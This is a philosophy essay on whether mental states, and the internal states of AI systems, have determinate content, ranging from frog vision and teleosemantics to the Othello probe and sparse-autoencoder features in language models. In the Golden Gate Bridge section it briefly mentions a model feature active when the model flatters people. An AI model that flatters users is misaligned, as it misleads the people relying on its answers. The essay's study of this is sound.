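Step 3 overlooks that two properties can always occur together and still have different effects. The frog's eye responds to a fly because the fly is small, dark and moving, and the frog benefits because the fly is nutritious. The fly's membership of the insect order Diptera causes neither the response nor the benefit. Selection is a causal process, so it can distinguish these properties even if no frog ever meets one without the others.

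But the reply leaves open which property to choose, because two of them contributed to selection. Neander illustrates the problem with antelopes. Suppose a change in their haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake. This let them live on higher ground, where they found better pasture and so had more offspring. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects. In the same way, it favoured the frog's eye for responding to small dark moving things, for helping the frog catch them and for getting it fed.

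Philosophers have defended nearly every option. Neander takes the signal's content to be the features that trigger it, and Millikan takes it to be the benefit. Nicholas Agar combines the two, so that the signal means *small dark moving frog food*. Manolo Martínez prefers *fly*, because the natural kind explains why the visible features and the food go together. Each theory yields a single content, or nearly so, but the history of frogs doesn't favour one theory over another. Neander supports hers by appealing to scientific theories of vision, on which the brain represents surface features before anything deeper. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's, arguing that it makes behaviour like the kimu's more rational.

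*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a 2021 paper by Marc Artiga, says that indeterminacy has done much to create the impression that the naturalistic project might be doomed. Karl Bergman argued the same year that teleosemanticists should accept indeterminacy in the frog's case. He thinks it is mild, rather like vagueness, and need not spread to human beliefs. That seems reasonable for frogs, since nobody has a strong independent reason to think their signals are more precise. But teleosemanticists then have to find something in human thinkers that makes the contents of their thoughts more definite.

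### From frogs to dogs

Maya learned DOG, so its function would have to come from her own history. Suppose she is a postwoman who uses the concept mainly to avoid bites, while her cousin is a shepherd who uses it to get help with sheep. If content is fixed by the property of dogs that made using the concept beneficial, her DOG might mean *biter* and his *herder*. Millikan could reply, as Martínez does about flies, that one natural kind explains both successes and so gives the two concepts the same content. This is a good reply for DOG, but it is less obviously available for DOORKNOB.

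David Papineau's theory is better suited to people, because it starts with desires. A desire's content is the effect that past selection favoured it for producing, and a belief's content is, roughly, the condition under which acting on the belief is guaranteed to satisfy the desire. If Maya wants food and a belief leads her to the fridge, the belief means that there is food in the fridge. But nobody acts on one belief alone, and Maya must also believe that the fridge is in the kitchen. Papineau therefore assigns conditions to whole sets of beliefs and works out each belief's contribution by comparing the sets. This might work, but it is hard to combine with semantic atomism.

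Teleosemantics must also rule out undetached rabbit parts, because eating a rabbit's parts is as nourishing as eating the rabbit. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Dan Ryder answers that evolution selected our visual systems for tracking objects, since the most natural causal explanation of their success is in terms of objects, not undetached parts. Similarly, nobody would explain why protons attract electrons by mentioning undetached parts of protons. Ryder admits that this assumes some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others. If none are, he says, there is nothing objective for thoughts to refer to anyway. The assumption is sensible, but Fodor could make it too, by saying that laws connect symbols only with natural candidates, so teleosemantics has no advantage here.

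Teleosemantics also has a problem that Fodor's theory avoids. In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that came into existence by coincidence. Swampman would talk just as Davidson did. But he has no history, so on standard versions of teleosemantics he has no functions and therefore no thoughts. Fodor can say that Swampman has thoughts because he has the same dispositions as Davidson.

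Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman could have thoughts is wrong. We can imagine impossible things, just as people in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H2O. Papineau says instead that his theory concerns only what thoughts are in the actual world, where there is no Swampman. Schulte objected in 2020 that if Swampman could have thoughts at all, thinking doesn't consist in having a history. Papineau's reply seems to give up too much, since the theory was supposed to say what content is.

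### Letting inferences decide

A theorist could use Maya's inferences to decide between candidate contents that her surroundings don't separate. Suppose she sees two ears above a wall and concludes that there is one rabbit behind it. If RABBIT meant *undetached rabbit part*, she should have concluded that there were at least two. She also thinks the dog is still in the garden when she shuts her eyes, which would be an odd thing to think about a retinal pattern. And since she assumes that no fox is a dog, DOG presumably doesn't mean *dog or fox*.

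On a pure inferential-role theory, content consists entirely of inferences like these. But each of these arguments depends on an assumption about what another symbol means. The one about foxes works only if FOX means *fox*, and the one about rabbits works only if ONE means *one*. A follower of Quine can reinterpret these symbols too, so that ONE means *parts of one animal*. If all the symbols are reinterpreted together, the pattern of inferences stays the same.

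Two-factor theories, which Hartry Field, Brian Loar and Ned Block developed in different forms, combine inferential role with reference or truth conditions. They handle familiar cases well. They distinguish CICERO from TULLY, which have the same reference but different roles, and the Earth concept WATER from its Twin Earth counterpart, which has the same role but refers to a different liquid.

But these cases don't require the role to affect the reference. If the two factors are independent, adding a role to RABBIT leaves its reference as indeterminate as before. The role helps only if it selects one referent from the candidates that causation allows. Causal connections with foxes and with single things would then keep the interpretations of FOX and ONE from shifting freely, but only if those connections are themselves determinate enough.

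That version gives up semantic atomism, as Fodor's conjunction test did. Again, this needn't make content private, since people who disagree about what rabbits eat all count them the same way. But the theorist still has to explain why counting affects reference but beliefs about carrots don't.

### The first butterfly

Jesse Prinz tries to narrow the candidates by adding a historical requirement. Besides having a lawlike connection to the concept, the referent must have been its "incipient cause", the thing that led the person to form it. This is meant to exclude lookalikes. If Maya formed MONARCH on seeing a monarch, the concept doesn't refer to a mimic she has never encountered. But the requirement would also make the jeweller's JADE refer only to jadeite or only to nephrite, depending on which she happened to see first. That seems too definite, since she might have handled both every day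 afterwards.

In *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, Artiga gives a similar example in which somebody forms a concept on seeing a caiman and then applies it to crocodiles for the rest of his life. On Prinz's theory, the concept refers to caimans, so he has misapplied it to every crocodile. Prinz suggests that the person acquired a second concept at some point. If he acquired it at the first crocodile, it seems any mistake could count as the start of a new concept, so nobody would ever misapply one. If he acquired it later, his usage must have suddenly become correct. Most people would say that the meaning changed gradually, but Prinz can't, because a concept's incipient cause doesn't change.

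The first encounter with a monarch is also an encounter with a butterfly, an insect and an image on the retina. To separate things from their appearances, Prinz asks whether monarchs would still cause the concept if they looked different. If so, the concept refers to a kind, and if not, it refers to an appearance. But as Artiga points out, monarchs, butterflies and insects are all kinds, so the test doesn't settle which of them the concept refers to. He also suspects that monarchs would still cause MONARCH only because it means *monarch*, which raises the same circularity worry that Fodor faced.

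### What it is like to think about rabbits

A different response to all this is that philosophers have been looking in the wrong place. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that conscious experience has content of its own, and that this includes the experience of thinking. Horgan later developed an argument about determinacy with George Graham. Put together, the reasoning is roughly this:

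1. When Maya thinks that rabbits have tails, she is definitely thinking about rabbits and not about collections of undetached rabbit parts.
2. Her causal connections, her history and her inferences don't make this so.
3. What it is like to think about rabbits differs from what it is like to think about collections of parts.
4. So the character of her experience makes her thought determinate.

Quine would reject the first premise. The second relies heavily on the failure of existing theories. A contributor to *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* who agrees that reductive theories fail still thinks this argument "is something and not nothing", but is not very strong on its own. The third premise is plausible for anyone who thinks in words, because "collections of undetached rabbit parts" is a clumsy phrase. But that might be a difference in how the words sound in her head, and the argument needs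 a difference that comes from the thought itself.

Representationalists about experience, such as Dretske and Michael Tye, have a more general reply. They say that what an experience is like consists in what it represents. Seeing a tomato feels the way it does because the experience represents something as red and round. If so, the character of an experience can't explain its content, because the content explains the character. Horgan and Tienson think instead that the character explains the content. It is hard to see how introspection could show who is right, since both sides expect character and content to go together.

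The Swampman case gives their side some support. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain, then Swampman has experiences, and when he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red. That seems to be a state with content, even though he has no history. Dretske denied that consciousness depends only on the brain's present state, while Neander and Papineau deny that a conscious creature must have states with content.

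Experience also can't supply everything that Fodor wanted. A person on Twin Earth can have exactly the same experiences as Maya while thinking about XYZ, so reference to water also requires some connection with the surroundings, as Horgan and Tienson accept. Their theory presupposes meaning, because they hold that experience can't be described without mentioning what it is about. They would say that this basic kind of content doesn't need a naturalistic explanation, or at least not one separate from that of consciousness.

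### Contents for a purpose

Frances Egan, an American philosopher of cognitive science, draws a different conclusion from the same failures. She raised the problem of undetached cow parts in *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, and she doubts that minor changes to informational theories or teleosemantics will yield the fine-grained content that mental representation seems to require.

In later work, including her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan separates two parts of a scientific explanation. The theory proper describes what a mechanism computes, often in mathematical terms. Researchers then add a "gloss" that relates the computation to something they want to understand. One researcher might describe the frog's signal as representing a bug, to explain how frogs feed, while another calls it a response to a moving dark spot, to explain how the retina works. Egan thinks they needn't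 disagree, because neither reports a deeper fact about what the signal means. She has praised Neander's treatment of the toad but denies that the science gives normal functions any explanatory role.

Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that this sort of view is a real alternative. She thinks that, when pressed, it risks becoming dualism, naturalism, or eliminativism, the view that there are no contents. The problem is clearest when the view is applied to people. A researcher's purposes can settle what to call a frog's signal, but those purposes also have contents. If those contents are only a gloss too, they depend on somebody else's purposes, and so on. Egan's account is attractive for retinas and toads, but it doesn't explain how a person like Maya thinks about dogs.

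Nicholas Shea is more optimistic. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he defends what he calls varitel semantics, on which different facts can give different systems their contents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a system has representations if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some outcome robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also responds to light might.
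2. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome. (Deliberate design can also do this job.)
3. Its inner parts stand in relations to the world that it can exploit. A part might correlate with something outside, or several parts might be related to one another as places are on a map.

The contents are then the facts that explain how the system succeeds. This gives content an explanatory role, and it doesn't require a sharp division between producers and consumers, which brains rarely have. It is less clear that the theory does better on determinacy. According to the encyclopedia, it determines content in much the same way as Millikan's and Papineau's theories, so Shea may also have to exclude infected flies. Some critics think his conditions are too permissive, and Egan has questioned how useful the resulting explanations are. Shea has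 replied to both. His book is mainly about mechanisms inside the mind, not beliefs, so DOG and DOORKNOB would need a further theory.

### The theories compared

In the table, DOG stands for whichever state the theory covers.

| Theory | Fox at dusk | Retinal pattern | Undetached dog parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Excluded if the law about foxes depends on the law about dogs, which Greenberg denies | Not clearly excluded | Excluded only with help from inferences |
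| Rupert's Best Test | Excluded if foxes have a lower success rate | Excluded only if patterns aren't natural kinds | Excluded only if parts aren't natural kinds |
| Millikan's teleosemantics | Excluded if dogs explain why using DOG paid off | Excluded | Excluded if whole objects explain success better |
| Neander's teleosemantics | Not excluded if the fox has the visible features that the eye responds to | Excluded by her second condition | Excluded if whole objects explain selection better |
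| Two-factor theories | Excluded if FOX already means *fox* and role affects reference | Excluded if other symbols already have contents | Excluded if ONE already means *one* |
| Prinz's mixed theory | Excluded if a dog came first | Excluded only with a further test | Not excluded |
| Phenomenal intentionality | Excluded if thinking about dogs has its own character | Excluded on the same condition | Excluded on the same condition |
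| Egan's view | Excluded only by a researcher's purposes | The same | The same |
| Shea's varitel semantics | Excluded if dogs explain the system's success | Excluded if distant objects explain it better | Excluded if whole objects explain it better |

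## Whether the internal states of artificial systems have determinate content

Most of these theories could apply to computers as well as brains. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank rejecting Lucie's mortgage application because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. She then points to one unit in the middle of the network, whose output starts with 13,483, and asks what *that* number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself.

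Lucie's two questions may need different answers. People read the score and act on it, so its meaning might come from those people. Nobody at the bank reads the 13,483, so if it has content, that content must come from something else.

Cappelen and Dever, as externalists, look for a system's content partly outside it, for instance in its causal history. The network learned to reproduce scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. But this history is compatible with more than one meaning for a score. Suppose the assessors were prejudiced against tenants. A low score for a reliable tenant is a mistake if it means *high risk*, but correct if it means *the assessors would have marked her down*.

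### Do a language model's words refer?

A language model is a network trained to predict how a text continues. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then adjusts each vector based on the tokens before it, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. For example, "mat" should get a higher probability than "aardvark" after "The cat sat on the".

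A model trained only on text has never seen or tasted an apple. A sceptic might say that it has learned which symbols follow which, and that no arrangement of symbols settles what the symbols refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the texts it learned from have histories. In their example, ants crawling through sand happen to trace out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, sends a friend the same sentence. The ants' trail means nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

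1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although all he knows of Peano comes from one false sentence that he read.
2. It does so because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
3. So if a language model belongs to that community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too, whatever experiences and beliefs it lacks.

The dispute is mainly about whether a model can belong to a linguistic community. Gary Ostertag denies that models intend to use words as other speakers do. Patrick Butlin thinks externalism supports the claim that chatbots refer, but not the claim that language models do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that small children refer to things without having clear thoughts about their linguistic community, so reference requires at most a modest intention. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention, and say they have no decisive argument that models'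 words refer.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a model's words can refer even if the model isn't a member of the linguistic community, as long as a suitable causal chain connects them to the original texts. They apply this even to very simple programs that choose each word based on the words just before it. If such a program uses a long enough stretch of preceding text, it copies passages, and the copies mean what the originals meant. A program that draws single words at random is a harder case, because the original texts don't determine how its words are combined into sentences.

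If a copying program's words can refer, reference requires very little. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the worry that reference then looks too thin, merely a historical link from an output to an object. The worry seems fair if the aim is to explain thought, since a printer can produce the word "Peano" without anything inside it standing for Peano. Fodor also explains the meaning of words by the content of thoughts, so he couldn't use the reference of a model's words to give content to its internal states.

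History doesn't make reference fully determinate either. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities, because its training texts come from many, and that its reference might therefore be highly indeterminate. For instance, when a model produces the word "football" without further context, its use may derive from both the British and American histories of the word. They add that people's words have the same problem on a smaller scale.

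### Discs on a board

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a model's activations, the temporary patterns of activity inside it as it processes a text, meet the main conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation.

Their main example is Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time. When the researchers changed the activations linked with a square, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

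The second result matters because a probe can find information that the model never uses. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish the information that a state carries from the system's use of it. They say that information alone leaves it unclear what a state represents. For example, the activity of a cell in the visual cortex may correlate with an edge in an image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so the cell might represent any of the three.

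Evidence about how a model uses its internal states narrows down what they might represent, but still leaves more than one candidate. The Othello model was trained only on lists of moves, so its states might represent complicated facts about those lists rather than squares on a board. The model also made suitable predictions for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, which counts against this interpretation. But a game with the same structure, in which players switch lamps between red and green, would produce the same lists and the same activations in a model trained on them. Goldstein and Levinstein accept the general point that structure alone doesn't determine what a state refers to, and suggest combining it with other conditions.

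Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly holds that information-based theories of content work well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition and democracy. Use-based theories do better with abstract concepts but often leave many indeterminacies, so philosophers increasingly combine the two.

None of this shows that models have minds. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust internal representations, but find the evidence inconclusive about whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Chalmers suggests that researchers can study a system's goals and representations, in a sense that applies even to a thermostat, without deciding whether the system has a mind. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, thinks an earlier question is still unanswered: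 how any physical system first comes to have states with content. In Wu's view, the leading theories all assume at some point that the system already represents things.

### From neurons to features

Lucie's bank was partly right about the single unit. Researchers had hoped that each neuron in a network would have one clear meaning, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-scale tool for finding better units. It takes the network's activation vector and rebuilds it as a sum:

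**activation vector ≈ (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …**

Each direction is a list of numbers, and researchers use the word "feature" for a direction together with its strength on a given input. Training makes the sum as accurate as possible while keeping most of the strengths at zero. A typical autoencoder therefore has very many features but uses only a few at a time.

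Chalmers describes the best-known example, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at any moment. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though Claude itself interpreted them. The researchers' labels included *Rwanda*, *neuroscience* and *sadness*, and just over half of London's 32 boroughs each seemed to have their own feature.

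These features resemble Fodor's simple symbols in that each seems to mean one thing and a limited stock of them combines in many ways, but a list of active features lacks the structure of the thoughts that Fodor's symbols form. Chalmers points out that if *kill* and *humans* are both active, a system might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Jiahai Feng and colleagues have found signs that models connect names with the right countries by giving their vectors matching values in a special part of the activation space. That might supply some of the missing structure, but so far the method covers only very restricted cases.

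### The bridge, the text or the tokens

One feature in the 2024 study responded strongly to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the feature, Claude kept writing about the bridge. They suggested that the feature corresponds to a concept of the bridge.

Other bridges can also activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which raises the disjunction problem again. If the feature means *Golden Gate Bridge*, its response to another bridge is a mistake or an association, but if it means *Golden Gate Bridge or something like it*, the response is correct. Fodor would ask whether other bridges activate the feature only because the Golden Gate Bridge does. Researchers can intervene on a network far more precisely than on a brain, but they still have to decide which intervention counts as breaking the connection between the feature and one particular bridge.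 Removing the feature's direction would break its connection with all of them.

The distality problem is worse for the feature than it was for Maya's DOG. People write about the bridge and photograph it, and their texts and pictures reach the model as tokens and numbers, which activate the feature. If San Francisco painted the bridge grey and renamed it, new texts and photographs might no longer activate the feature, but the old ones still would. So the feature's connection with the bridge depends on its connection with the texts and pictures, and not the reverse. By Fodor's test, the feature seems to be about the texts and pictures.

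His reply about retinal patterns partly works here too, since an English sentence and a photograph share no tokens or shapes. But the network's range of inputs is as fixed as Maya's, and again we can't predict the feature's activity better from the bridge than from the input itself.

The feature's effects in the network don't clearly favour the bridge as its content either. Amplifying the feature makes the model produce *text about the bridge*, which is another of the candidates. Chalmers discusses a feature labelled *sycophancy*, which is active when the model flatters people, and warns that a system can flatter people without having any concept of flattery. So a feature that causes a certain kind of behaviour needn't represent that behaviour or its subject.

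Chalmers says it is tricky to determine whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. He thinks models can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world, and that they arguably inherit meanings from the language they use. An atomist has some reason to agree, because if botanists can connect Maya's ELM with elms, writers and photographers can presumably connect a model's feature with a bridge. This makes the bridge a legitimate candidate for the feature's content, but it doesn't rule out the other candidates.

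### What is inside the Einstein feature

The comparison with atoms also assumes that features are basic parts of the network. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further.

To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and also used two existing ones for the newer Gemma 2 2B. They added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. Some features made the smaller autoencoder less accurate because they duplicated features it already had. Others made it more accurate, so it must have been missing something. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the autoencoder with 768 features had nothing similar.

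To see whether features divide, they trained another autoencoder on the features themselves. It had to rebuild 49,152 GPT-2 features from a stock of 2,304 simpler ones, using about four for each. The results looked like this:

| Original feature | Some of the simpler features it divided into |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, references to Ireland, words starting with R |
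| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

These lists are informative, but they aren't definitions. A language model given descriptions of the simpler features correctly identified which of five original features they came from 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But many famous scientists besides Einstein have names that begin with E, and Californian cities are not part of what "Android" means. The lists look more like the associations that atomists attach to a simple symbol. The simpler features also accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the originals, and whatever singles out Einstein may lie in the rest. The initial letters suggest that the features partly track text, since an initial letter is a property of Einstein's name rather than of Einstein himself.

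Leask and colleagues explain why larger autoencoders tend to learn compound features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one could have nine, including one for *blue square*, and use only that one. Training rewards using few features at a time, so it favours the second arrangement. The *blue square* feature resembles Lemanek's simple concept REDSQUARE, which refers to the same things as a complex concept. But the feature's simplicity may come from how researchers trained the autoencoder, and the network itself may still represent colour and shape separately.

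### Training the same autoencoder twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested uniqueness more directly. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 33,000 features, on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M. The autoencoders received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. The researchers then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall.

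By their criterion, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so they weren't all noise. Agreement was higher with an older autoencoder design and with longer training, and lower when the autoencoders had more features.

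Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features that the network really uses. The evidence has since become more mixed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that atomic features exist. They suppose that a network builds its activations from *M* features, with at most *K* active at once. If the features combine freely enough, they prove the following about any rival set that reproduces the activations exactly:

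- If it also has *M* features and uses at most *K* at once, it is the same set.
- It can't always manage with fewer than *K* at once.
- If it has fewer than *M* features in total, it must sometimes use at least 2*K*.

They illustrate the idea with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree" for both. This saves a word until she has to describe a tree by itself, when she needs both "sidewalktree" and a new word, "nosidewalk", instead of just "tree".

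Peng and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist. It says only that if a network's activations have this structure, the features are unique. They therefore derived predictions from the theory. Autoencoders should find the commonest atomic features first and keep them as they grow, so small and large ones should have many features in common. To test this, they trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two large models that turn texts into vectors:

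- About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger one.
- Pairs of autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. An older statistical method mostly gave 0%, and never more than 15%.
- Some broad features disappeared as the autoencoders grew, because narrower ones replaced them, but returned in the largest autoencoders alongside the narrower ones.

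These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Seventy per cent of 4,000 features is 2,800, which is only about 2% of the features in the largest autoencoder. A core of common features could be stable even if most of the others changed between training runs. Paulo and Belrose's results fit this only partly. The most frequently active features did appear in all nine autoencoders, but many unshared features were active more often than shared ones. The two studies also used different kinds of model, and Peng and colleagues say that their predictions hold only if researchers choose a suitable number of active features.

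Work from the same month suggests the question is still open. The subtitle of *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) refers to "hidden polysemanticity and redundancy", which would mean some features with a single label respond to several things. According to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that features are reproducible.

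A feature can also depend on context in a way that its label hides. Paulo and Belrose describe a 2024 finding by David Chanin and colleagues that when an autoencoder has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion", the specific feature can prevent the general one from activating on "lion". Judged by what activates it, the general feature stands for *starts with L but isn't "lion"*. Saying that it means *starts with L* and sometimes fails to respond requires a theory that allows for error, which the autoencoder doesn't provide.

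### Unique features and definite reference

Even if Peng and colleagues are right, a unique set of features needn't have definite referents. Their theorem is about how to write one vector as a sum of others. It would hold whether the bridge feature referred to the bridge, to text about the bridge or to the bridge's undetached parts.

Features could also have definite referents without being unique. A sailor can give a ship's position by latitude and longitude, or by its distance and direction from a lighthouse. The two methods use different numbers, but each number has a definite meaning. So even if two autoencoders learn mostly different features, the features of each could still be determinate.

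The disagreement does threaten the claim that features are the network's own symbols. Fodor needs to identify a symbol by its physical form before he can ask which property is connected with it by law. If nothing about the network makes one set of directions its symbols, there is no definite symbol for the law to connect with bridges.

Agreement between networks doesn't establish reference either. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which models represent things more alike as they get larger and better, because they all approximate the same reality. Their evidence was that models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that such agreement can't solve the disjunction problem, because it doesn't explain why a state has one content and not another.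 Fodor and Lepore had made much the same objection to Churchland about matching patterns in two brains. Landau and Keren also report a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models have more opportunities to agree by chance. Once they corrected for this, many of the effects disappeared, though some more local similarities remained.

Landau and Keren recommend studying what other parts of a network do with a state, and how that helps the network succeed at a task. They doubt whether it makes sense to ask about content apart from any particular task. The bridge feature shows why the task could matter. Suppose most texts gave the wrong length for the Golden Gate Bridge. Training a model to predict text would reward it for repeating the mistake, so its success would depend on what people had written and not on the bridge. If engineers instead trained the model to plan repairs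 and corrected it whenever a new cable turned out too short, it would succeed only by getting the bridge's length right.
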